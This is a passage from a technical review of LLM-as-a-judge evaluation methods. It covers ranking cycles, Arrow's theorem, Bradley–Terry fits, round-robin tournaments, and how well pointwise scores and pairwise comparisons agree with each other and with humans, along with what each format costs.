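Requiring a win in every column makes wins transitive, because if A beats B and B beats C in every column, then A also beats C in every column. But it leaves many pairs undecided. If the columns rank models independently and at random, the rule decides 25% of pairs with three columns and only 0.2% with ten. Treating the undecided pairs as ties can make ties intransitive. For example, if A scores 3 and 3, B scores 0 and 4, and C scores 1 and 1, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

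Missing scores can produce a cycle even when no majority vote is involved. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three students with grades in two subjects each. X has an A in English and a B in maths, Y has an A in history and a B in English, and Z has an A in maths and a B in history. Someone who compares each pair on the one subject they share will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. An evaluator who compares each pair of models only on the prompts that both answered can get a cycle in the same way.

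### Win rates and Arrow's theorem

Ranking models by their average win rate against all the others also avoids cycles. Each of the three models above wins half of its comparisons, so they tie. This method gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting method based on average ranks. However, the order of two models can depend on which other models the evaluator includes.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, used published results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to show that adding a model to a ranking can change the order of the others. On world history, they ranked 15 models by combining their ranks on accuracy, response time and answer length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was the least accurate of the 16 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and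 slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude 3 Opus down a place on response time but not GPT-3.5. Adding one model changed the order of existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Arrow's impossibility theorem shows why an evaluator can't fix every problem at once. With three or more options, no rule based only on rankings can meet all four of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- The result is always a ranking.
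- If every column puts A above B, so does the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the columns order A and B.
- No single column always decides the result.

Majority rule fails the first condition, average win rates fail the third, and strict priority fails the fourth because the first column's ranking always prevails. Averages of pointwise scores can meet all four because they use the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as the rankings. This assumes that the gaps are comparable. Adding another model doesn't change the averages of A and B as long as the judge scores each answer separately.

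### How often a majority is cyclic

If three columns each contain a random ranking of three models, there are $6^3 = 216$ equally likely combinations. A majority cycle appears only when the columns contain the three rotations of one ranking, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. There are two such sets, and each can be assigned to the columns in six ways, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 1 in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this figure to show that human majorities are likely to contain cycles when there are many responses.

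With a very large number of random rankings, the chance rises to

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3} \approx 8.8\%.$$

The first term is the 25% chance of a cycle if the three majority results were independent coin flips. The second term reduces this chance because the results are related. Any column that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C.

Real models should produce fewer cycles because some are better than others overall. Suppose that on a typical prompt A has a 55% chance of beating B, B has a 55% chance of beating C, and A has a 60% chance of beating C. On 805 independent prompts, the number in AlpacaEval, A would fail to win a majority against B only about 0.2% of the time. A cycle would be even less likely, because it would require either that C beat A on most prompts or that B beat A and C beat B.

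Adding prompts doesn't remove a cycle that comes from the models' different strengths. Suppose the three columns in the first table stood for coding, writing and mathematics, and a benchmark had 1,000 prompts of each kind with the same scores. Each model would still beat the next one in the cycle on two-thirds of the prompts.

Gordienko and colleagues found such a cycle on MMLU's formal logic questions.

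| Model | Accuracy | Response time | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

If a model beats another by doing better on at least two of three criteria (higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers), then GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Very small differences can decide the majority. GPT-3.5 was 25 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4, but it won because it was 0.08 seconds faster and its answers were a sixth of a byte shorter.

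At least one cycle like this appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. The search covered 20 combinations of three metrics and more than a thousand sets of three models per subject, so this count does not show that cycles are common. In a separate test, Gordienko and colleagues measured how often the majority produced a ranking for a given set of models and three metrics.

| Number of models | MMLU results | Random rankings |
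|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 80.0% | 14.2% |

Real results were much more consistent than random ones, especially in larger sets, partly because four of the six metrics in this test measured accuracy in slightly different ways and gave nearly the same ranking. Across all the sets of models, the majority always produced a ranking when all three metrics measured accuracy. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it did so 81% of the time. An evaluator will therefore see few cycles when combining several versions of one criterion, and more when combining criteria that rank models differently.

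Criteria can disagree without causing a cycle. One sufficient condition is single-peakedness, which means that the models can be arranged in a line so that each criterion ranks one model highest and ranks the models on each side of it lower the further away they are. For three models, this means that at least one model, M, is never ranked last. A cycle would require a majority of the criteria to rank another model above M. Because M is never last, those criteria must rank that other model first, so it beats both of the others and there can't be a cycle.

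On MMLU's questions about human ageing, for example, each of three models led on a different metric, but an older version of GPT-4 was never last and beat each of the others on two of the three metrics. In the formal logic results, each model came last on one metric, so the condition fails.

Judges are also less likely to produce a cyclic majority if they mostly agree. But a majority of judges is not necessarily more accurate than one good judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges compared nine systems, and the ranking from their majority verdicts had a Kendall's tau of 0.778 with the ranking from human votes. Two of the judges each reached 0.889 on their own.

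### Cycles among 20 models

Xu and colleagues found no strict cycles among their 20 models after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's direct comparisons over all instructions and both orders. They made four calls for each comparison, two per order.

They then kept only one of the four calls for each comparison, chosen at random. This time a cycle appeared, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. They repeated the random selection 50 times and measured how far the win rates departed from a Bradley–Terry model. The average deviation was 0.00054, compared to 0.00040 when they used all four calls. Both figures are hundreds of times smaller than the deviations they found on individual instructions.

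Xu and colleagues suggest that cycles were rare at this level because most of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on individual instructions were transitive and outweighed the rest. This can't be the whole explanation, because a majority can be cyclic even if the results on every prompt are transitive, as the first table shows. For cycles to be rare, the models must also have differed enough in overall strength, or their relative strengths must have been similar enough across prompts.

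The rankings still depended on which model served as the baseline. On average, any two of the 20 rankings placed only 61% of models in the same position. Some of these changes would occur even with a perfectly transitive judge, because a win rate from 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the order of closely matched models.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how much evidence a baseline provides. A prompt helps to separate two models only if their results against the baseline differ. This happened in 45% of cases with o3 as the baseline, and in only 61% with the best baseline, o3 Mini. To detect that one model is better on 55% of the prompts that separate them, an evaluator needs about 617 such prompts. With o3 as the baseline, the benchmark would need about 1,372 prompts in total, but Arena-Hard has only 750.

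### Comparing every pair

Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of models. For 20 models this means 190 pairs instead of 19. They add up the judge's win probabilities for each pair, fit a Bradley–Terry model to the totals, and rank the models by their fitted strengths. They checked this ranking against human votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Ranking method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
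|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| One baseline, adjusted for length | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round robin, adjusted for length | 96.4% | 86.3% |

The improvement in the last two rows means that the tournament put 177 of the 190 pairs in the same order as the human votes, instead of 173. Adjusting for the judge's preference for long answers made a much bigger difference than changing the tournament.

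The gain also doesn't show that non-transitive preferences were the problem. A round robin uses ten times as many comparisons and gives each model 19 opponents, so it would probably produce a better ranking even if the judge's preferences were transitive.

To reduce the number of matches, Xu and colleagues propose a tournament that adds one model at a time. After a first match against a random opponent, the new model faces the remaining opponent closest to it in estimated strength each time. The number of opponents grows logarithmically with the number of models, so adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes about five matches. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the full round robin.

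### What a fitted ranking hides

A Bradley–Terry fit gives each model a single strength, so it always produces a ranking, whatever the comparison results. Suppose A beats B on 60% of prompts, B beats C on 60%, and C beats A on 55%. These win rates form a strict cycle, but the fit still ranks the models A, B, C.

The order comes from each model's total wins. Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of prompts on which model $i$ beats model $j$, $\beta_i$ the strength of model $i$, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. If every pair meets on the same number of prompts, the best-fitting strengths satisfy

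$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}.$$

The fitted wins must therefore add up to the actual wins for each model. A's win rates against the other two add up to 105%, B's to 100% and C's to 95%, so the ranking is A, B, C. *RankJudge* (2026) likewise notes that when every judge evaluates every test item, the judges' Bradley–Terry order matches their order by number of correct verdicts.

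An evaluator can still see the cycle by comparing the fitted win rates with the actual ones. In this example, the fit implies that A beats C about 53% of the time, but the actual rate is 45%. A ranking published without the underlying win rates would hide the difference.

Simpler methods also hide cycles. For example, averaging each item's win probabilities gives each item one number, so sorting by the averages produces a ranking. *Who can we trust?* (2026) says that this averaging "does not enforce any global ranking structure", but that is true only of the probabilities for individual pairs.

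In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) create variants of each prompt, then filter out cycles and intransitive ties among the resulting comparisons before fitting a ranking. This may make the ranking more stable, but the remaining comparisons can't show how consistent the judge was originally.

### Win rates from pointwise scores

Xu and colleagues' model-level results come from direct comparisons, so they don't show whether win rates derived from pointwise scores form cycles. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed such win rates in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. Their judges scored each answer from 18 models separately. The researchers then converted the scores into a preference for each pair of answers to the same prompt and ranked the models by the share of comparisons they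 won. The table gives the Spearman correlations between Chatbot Arena's ranking and the rankings based on win rates and average scores.

| Judge | AlpacaEval: average score | AlpacaEval: win rate | Arena-Hard: average score | Arena-Hard: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.560 | 0.884 | 0.686 | 0.721 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.205 | 0.476 | 0.674 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.963 | 0.940 |
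| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.849 | 0.861 | 0.946 | 0.909 |

On AlpacaEval, win rates did better than average scores for all four judges, by a wide margin for the two open-weight ones. Gao and colleagues explain that these two judges gave most answers very similar scores, so the averages barely separated the models, while converting the scores to wins preserved small differences between answers to the same prompt. An average also keeps these differences, since every model answered the same prompts, but it lets a few large gaps outweigh many small ones, whereas a win rate counts each gap equally.

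Counting small gaps as much as large ones helps only if the small gaps reflect real differences in quality. On Arena-Hard, win rates did worse for three of the four judges, and Mixtral's correlation fell from 0.674 to 0.269. Converting to win rates is therefore not a reliable improvement for weaker judges.

A Bradley–Terry fit to the same derived preferences gave the same correlations as the win rates in all eight cases. Both methods give each model one number, so neither would reveal a cycle among the head-to-head results. A comparison with Chatbot Arena wouldn't reveal one either. An evaluator who has stored the scores can check for cycles without calling the judge again, by finding which model in each pair wins on more prompts.

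## Whether derived preferences agree with direct comparison and with people

Preferences derived from one stored score per response are always transitive, but they can disagree with the same judge's direct comparisons and with people's preferences. Transitivity, agreement between pointwise scores and direct comparisons, and accuracy are separate properties, so an evaluator has to measure each one.

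### Transitive and wrong

Suppose people rank the bread responses A, B, C from best to worst, and a judge's direct comparisons give the same order. But when the judge scores each response alone, it rewards friendliness and gives A a 5, B a 6 and C an 8. The preferences derived from these scores are transitive, but they contradict both the direct comparisons and the human ranking on all three pairs.

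Suppose a second judge's direct comparisons form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). That judge agrees with people on two of the three pairs, so it is more accurate than the first judge, whose preferences are transitive. Brocai and Becker's results with real judges also suggest that non-transitivity is only a weak guide to accuracy.

Pointwise scores and pairwise comparisons can agree because they make the same mistakes, and they can disagree often even when they are about equally accurate. If there are no ties, they disagree on a pair only when exactly one of them is right. If scores are right on 88% of pairs and comparisons on 90.5%, they might disagree on as few as 2.5% of pairs, or on as many as 21.5% if they never make the same mistake.

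### SAGE's consistency rates

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also compares the two formats on its SAGE questions. Judges scored every answer twice, and Feng and colleagues averaged the two scores. They called a judgment consistent if the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison.

| Judge | Consistent, easy set | Consistent, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% |
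| GPT-4o-mini | 70.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 53.1% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.2% | 38.4% |

The paper doesn't say how it treats ties, but it probably counts them as inconsistent. All 13 judges scored below 50% on the hard set, whereas two unrelated formats would agree on about half of all pairs if both always picked a winner. Without ties, DeepSeek's rate of 20% would mean that its scores and comparisons usually pointed in opposite directions, which is much less likely. Read literally, the definition would even count a pair that tied in both formats as inconsistent. If 40% of GPT-5-Chat's hard pairs involved a tie and counted as inconsistent, for example, its rate of 41.5% would mean that the formats agreed on 69% of the remaining pairs.

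The results for safety questions also suggest that ties are responsible. On the easy set, Gemini 2.5 Pro was consistent on 78.5% of factual pairs but only 34.4% of safety pairs. Its direct comparisons on the safety questions were steady, failing the swap test on 10% of pairs. The low consistency may have arisen because several answers refused a harmful request and all got full marks.

These rates are a poor way to choose a judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest swap failures of the 13 judges on the hard set but ranked eighth for consistency between formats, while Llama 3.1 8B had the most swap failures and ranked third. The rates also depend on the prompt. Telling judges not to explain their verdicts raised Gemini's rate on the hard set to 40.4% and lowered Llama's to 31.5%.

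Feng and colleagues suggest that scoring relies on a poorly calibrated internal scale, while comparison gives the judge more context. They didn't test this explanation. SAGE works without human labels, so its consistency rates can't show which format was right when the two disagreed.

### TrustJudge's conflict ratio

Wang, Song and colleagues do state how they treat ties. Let $c(A, B)$ be the result of the direct comparison: 1 if A wins, −1 if B wins, and 0 for a tie. A pair is in conflict if

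$$\operatorname{sgn}\big(s(A) - s(B)\big) \neq c(A, B),$$

and the conflict ratio is the share of pairs in conflict. This includes pairs where the lower-scored response wins, but also pairs where the scores tie and the comparison picks a winner, or the scores differ and the comparison ties.

Coarse scales therefore raise the ratio mechanically. If scores tie on a share $t$ of pairs and comparisons tie on a share $u$, at most the smaller of the two shares can tie in both formats, so

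$$\text{conflict ratio} \geq |t - u|.$$

GPT-5's scores tied far more often than its comparisons on Landesberg's matched pairs, so the conflict ratio would be at least 56% even if the two formats never picked opposite winners. Removing every tie from the scores would still leave conflicts, because each tie in the comparisons would then count as one.

TrustJudge reduces conflicts by replacing the judge's single score with an average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. It also asks for scores out of 100 instead of 5. The table shows the conflict ratio Wang, Song and colleagues found as they added these changes, and with the full method.

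| Judge | Single score, 5 points | Average, 5 points | Average, 100 points | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% | 26.10% | 24.54% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% | 17.08% | 17.94% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 25.50% | 24.01% | 22.60% |

The 100-point scale reduced conflicts for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, but conflicts for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly, from 17.08% to 17.94%. This is an exception to the paper's claim elsewhere that finer scales consistently reduce conflicts. The exception makes sense because averages of probabilities rarely tie even on a five-point scale, so a finer scale can't remove many more ties.

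The two scoring changes alone don't explain the full method's result of 14.89% for Llama 3.1 70B. The rest of the effect may come from how TrustJudge combines the two orders of a comparison, which leaves fewer ties in the pairwise results.

Reducing conflicts did not always make scores more accurate. Wang, Song and colleagues checked whether TrustJudge's score or the judge's original score was closer to a human-checked reference. For Llama 3.2 3B, conflicts fell from 36.65% to 29.15%, but on the five-point scale TrustJudge's score was closer only 45% of the time. This test is somewhat unfair to TrustJudge because its scores are averages, and an average of 3.9 can't exactly match a reference of 4 as a whole-number score can. On the 100-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer 55% of the time.

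The benefit also varied by task. With three smaller judges, averaging reduced the conflict ratio from 23.3% to 20.6% across eight kinds of question, but the ratio barely changed on mathematics (19.4% before and 19.6% after). Conflicts were much more common when judges assessed factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately. Llama 3.1 70B's conflict ratio then averaged 52.2% with ordinary scores and 41.5% with TrustJudge.

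### Which format is more accurate

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that whether comparisons are more stable than scores and closer to human judgment depends on the judge. Researchers often say that they are, as *Who can we trust?* does in its review of earlier work. The table gives Wang, Zhang and Choi's accuracy figures on RewardBench. All the figures use averages of the judge's probabilities, and the formats that show two responses combine the results from both orders.

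| Judge | Pointwise scoring | Joint scoring | Direct comparison | Direct comparison, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 76.8% | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1% | 71.0% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2% | 70.8% | 48.8% | 69.7% |

GPT-4o did best with direct comparison, while the three smaller judges did best with pointwise scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi think a judge needs to be fairly capable to make use of a second response. They recommend direct comparison for large judges and pointwise scoring for small ones, both without written reasoning.

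The advice to use scores with small judges depends on leaving out the reasoning. When Llama 3.1 8B explained itself first, its pointwise accuracy fell to 72.7%, below its 74.2% with direct comparison. Prometheus, a model trained for judging, was also less accurate with scores (64.6%) than with comparisons (69.7%). An evaluator who wants explanations, or who can't see the judge's probabilities, therefore can't assume that a small judge will do better with scores.

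The gap was larger for GPT-4o on MT-Bench, where its best results were 87.3% with direct comparison and 83.6% with pointwise scores. Llama reached 81.5% with pointwise scores and 80.0% with direct comparison. Evidence on stronger judges is mixed, since direct comparison helped GPT-5 on Landesberg's matched pairs but not in the smaller test with four responses per prompt.

The accuracy of direct comparison also depends on the prompt's wording. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tested several comparison prompts with 11 open-weight judges on five human-labelled datasets. The seven prompts that used no outside reference answer had average accuracies between 71.2% and 74.6% across the five datasets.

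Prompt wording mattered much more on LLMBar-Adversarial, where one response looks better than it is. Accuracy ranged from 54.0% to 71.5% across the same seven prompts. Jeong and colleagues' method, which has the judge assess each response separately before comparing them, did best. Giving the judge a reference answer written by GPT-4o raised accuracy to 74.9%.

Scores did at least as well as comparisons in a test that measured both against human ratings rather than human comparisons. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini read the titles and abstracts of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The model rated each paper separately out of 10 and also compared papers directly, and the comparisons were used to calculate Elo ratings. On 232 papers, the rank correlations with reviewers'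 average scores were almost identical, at 0.422 for separate ratings and 0.410 for Elo.

The two methods gave very different results when Huang and Zhou used them to accept or reject papers. They set the threshold at 6 out of 10, and 97% of the separate ratings fell between 6 and 8. Using those ratings, they therefore rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, compared with 66.4% using Elo. Most of this difference came from where the ratings fell on the scale, not from how they ordered the papers.

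Huang and Zhou ran the judge on all 11,513 scored submissions and set each method's threshold to reject the same share of papers as the reviewers' scores did. Separate ratings agreed with the reviewers slightly better than Elo did, with a kappa of 0.112 against 0.079, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both values are low, since a single human reviewer reached 0.341 when compared with the average of the others.

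Moving a threshold doesn't affect derived preferences, because it doesn't change which paper has the higher score. A judge that is too generous can therefore be useless for accepting and rejecting papers but still rank them as well as a judge that compares them directly. Coarse ratings do create ties, however, and 87 of the 232 papers shared the top rating.

Some published figures for pointwise and pairwise judging aren't directly comparable. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people 86% of the time when scoring Romanian answers and 90% when comparing them. The first figure is for faithfulness and the second for relevance, so the difference could come from the criteria.

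### Lost distinctions or added bias

When scores and comparisons disagree, the scores may not reflect a real difference, or the comparison may have exaggerated an irrelevant one. These two problems should produce different patterns of error.

If scoring loses distinctions, most disagreements should involve tied or nearly tied scores, and the direct comparison should usually be right in those cases. Landesberg found this pattern for GPT-5. TrustJudge's results also suggest that scoring loses distinctions. For Llama 3.1 70B, replacing single scores with probability-weighted averages on the same five-point scale cut conflicts by about a quarter, so the judge's probabilities contained information that its single scores left out.

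That information can also be useful in training. Wang, Song and colleagues used scores to choose preferred responses, then trained two models on those preferences. Llama 3.1 8B won 24.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons when the preferences came from averages on a 100-point scale, compared with 20.9% when they came from ordinary five-point scores. For Qwen2.5 7B, the win rates were 18.8% and 15.1%.

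If comparison adds bias, a judge that sees both responses should sometimes do worse than guessing. Failing to tell responses apart can't cause this, because guessing on every tied pair would still give 50%. Wang, Zhang and Choi found worse-than-chance results on Chat Hard, RewardBench's set of tricky pairs, with joint scoring and direct comparison, which both put the two responses in one prompt. Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 58.8% of these pairs with pointwise scores, but only 45.0% with joint scoring and 44.1% with direct comparison. Mistral 7B fell from 49.1% to 39.3% and 36.3%.

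GPT-4o's accuracy on Chat Hard was almost the same with pointwise scores (79.8%) and direct comparison (79.4%), but it fell to 70.8% with joint scoring. On reasoning questions, direct comparison raised its accuracy from 88.0% to 93.6%. Seeing a second response can therefore help a strong judge on some questions and mislead it on others.

Both explanations can apply to the same pair. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, the speech judge UniSRM usually gave a recording the same score with and without added silence, but in direct comparisons it chose the version with added silence only 7% of the time. The scores did not show this strong preference, which is a loss only if silence should count against a recording.

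Some disagreements are noise. The unstable verdicts in *The Coin Flip Judge?* are a likely example, because neither judge's average scores differed significantly between the two sets of responses. Running each comparison several times would reveal such noise, but not a consistent bias, such as a judge choosing the friendlier response every time.

A direct test would run both formats several times on pairs with verified labels, with comparisons in both orders. The most informative pairs would be those where the scores clearly favour one response and the comparison consistently favours the other. Exactly one format must be right on each of these pairs, so the labels would show which is wrong more often. Pairs with tied scores are less useful on their own because the scores don't favour either response. Editing irrelevant features, as Tripathi and colleagues did, would then show whether those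 features caused the errors.

Agreement also depends on where the labels come from. People who see two responses side by side may notice the same irrelevant differences as a judge that compares them, so a biased comparison could agree with a biased label. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* focuses on direct comparison partly because many human-labelled datasets use that format. In Huang and Zhou's test, reviewers had rated papers individually, and comparisons had no advantage. Labels that a program can check, such as whether a response has the required number of paragraphs, don't favour either format.

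### What each format costs

Scoring $n$ responses takes $n$ calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$ calls, or $n(n-1)$ in both orders.

| Responses | Scores | All pairs, one order | All pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 380 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 |

Scoring two responses once each takes two calls, and so does comparing them in both orders, although each comparison prompt is longer because it contains both responses. As responses are added, the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of scores. SAGE needs 19,500 comparisons for one set of answers, while scoring each answer once would take 3,900 calls. Even so, Feng and colleagues put the price of those 19,500 comparisons at less than $7 with an inexpensive model.

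A fair test of accuracy should give both formats the same number of model calls. Comparing every pair of 20 responses in both orders takes 380 calls, which is enough to score each response 19 times. Those scores could then be averaged.

Evaluators can also compare only some of the pairs. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends this for sets of hundreds of items, with a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into a single scale. Huang and Zhou used 1,160 comparisons for their 232 papers, about 4% of the 26,796 possible pairs. The full set of 11,513 submissions had more than 66 million possible pairs, and their comparisons took about 12.5 calls per paper. Separate ratings took three calls per paper and agreed better with reviewers once the thresholds matched.

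A strong judge can also rank all the responses in a single call. Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o do this with six responses per prompt on MT-Bench. GPT-4o's rankings were 86.8% accurate, better than its pointwise scores and close to its best result with direct comparison. A single ranked list can't contain a cycle, but GPT-4o showed more position bias in this format than when it compared the responses in pairs before writing the list.
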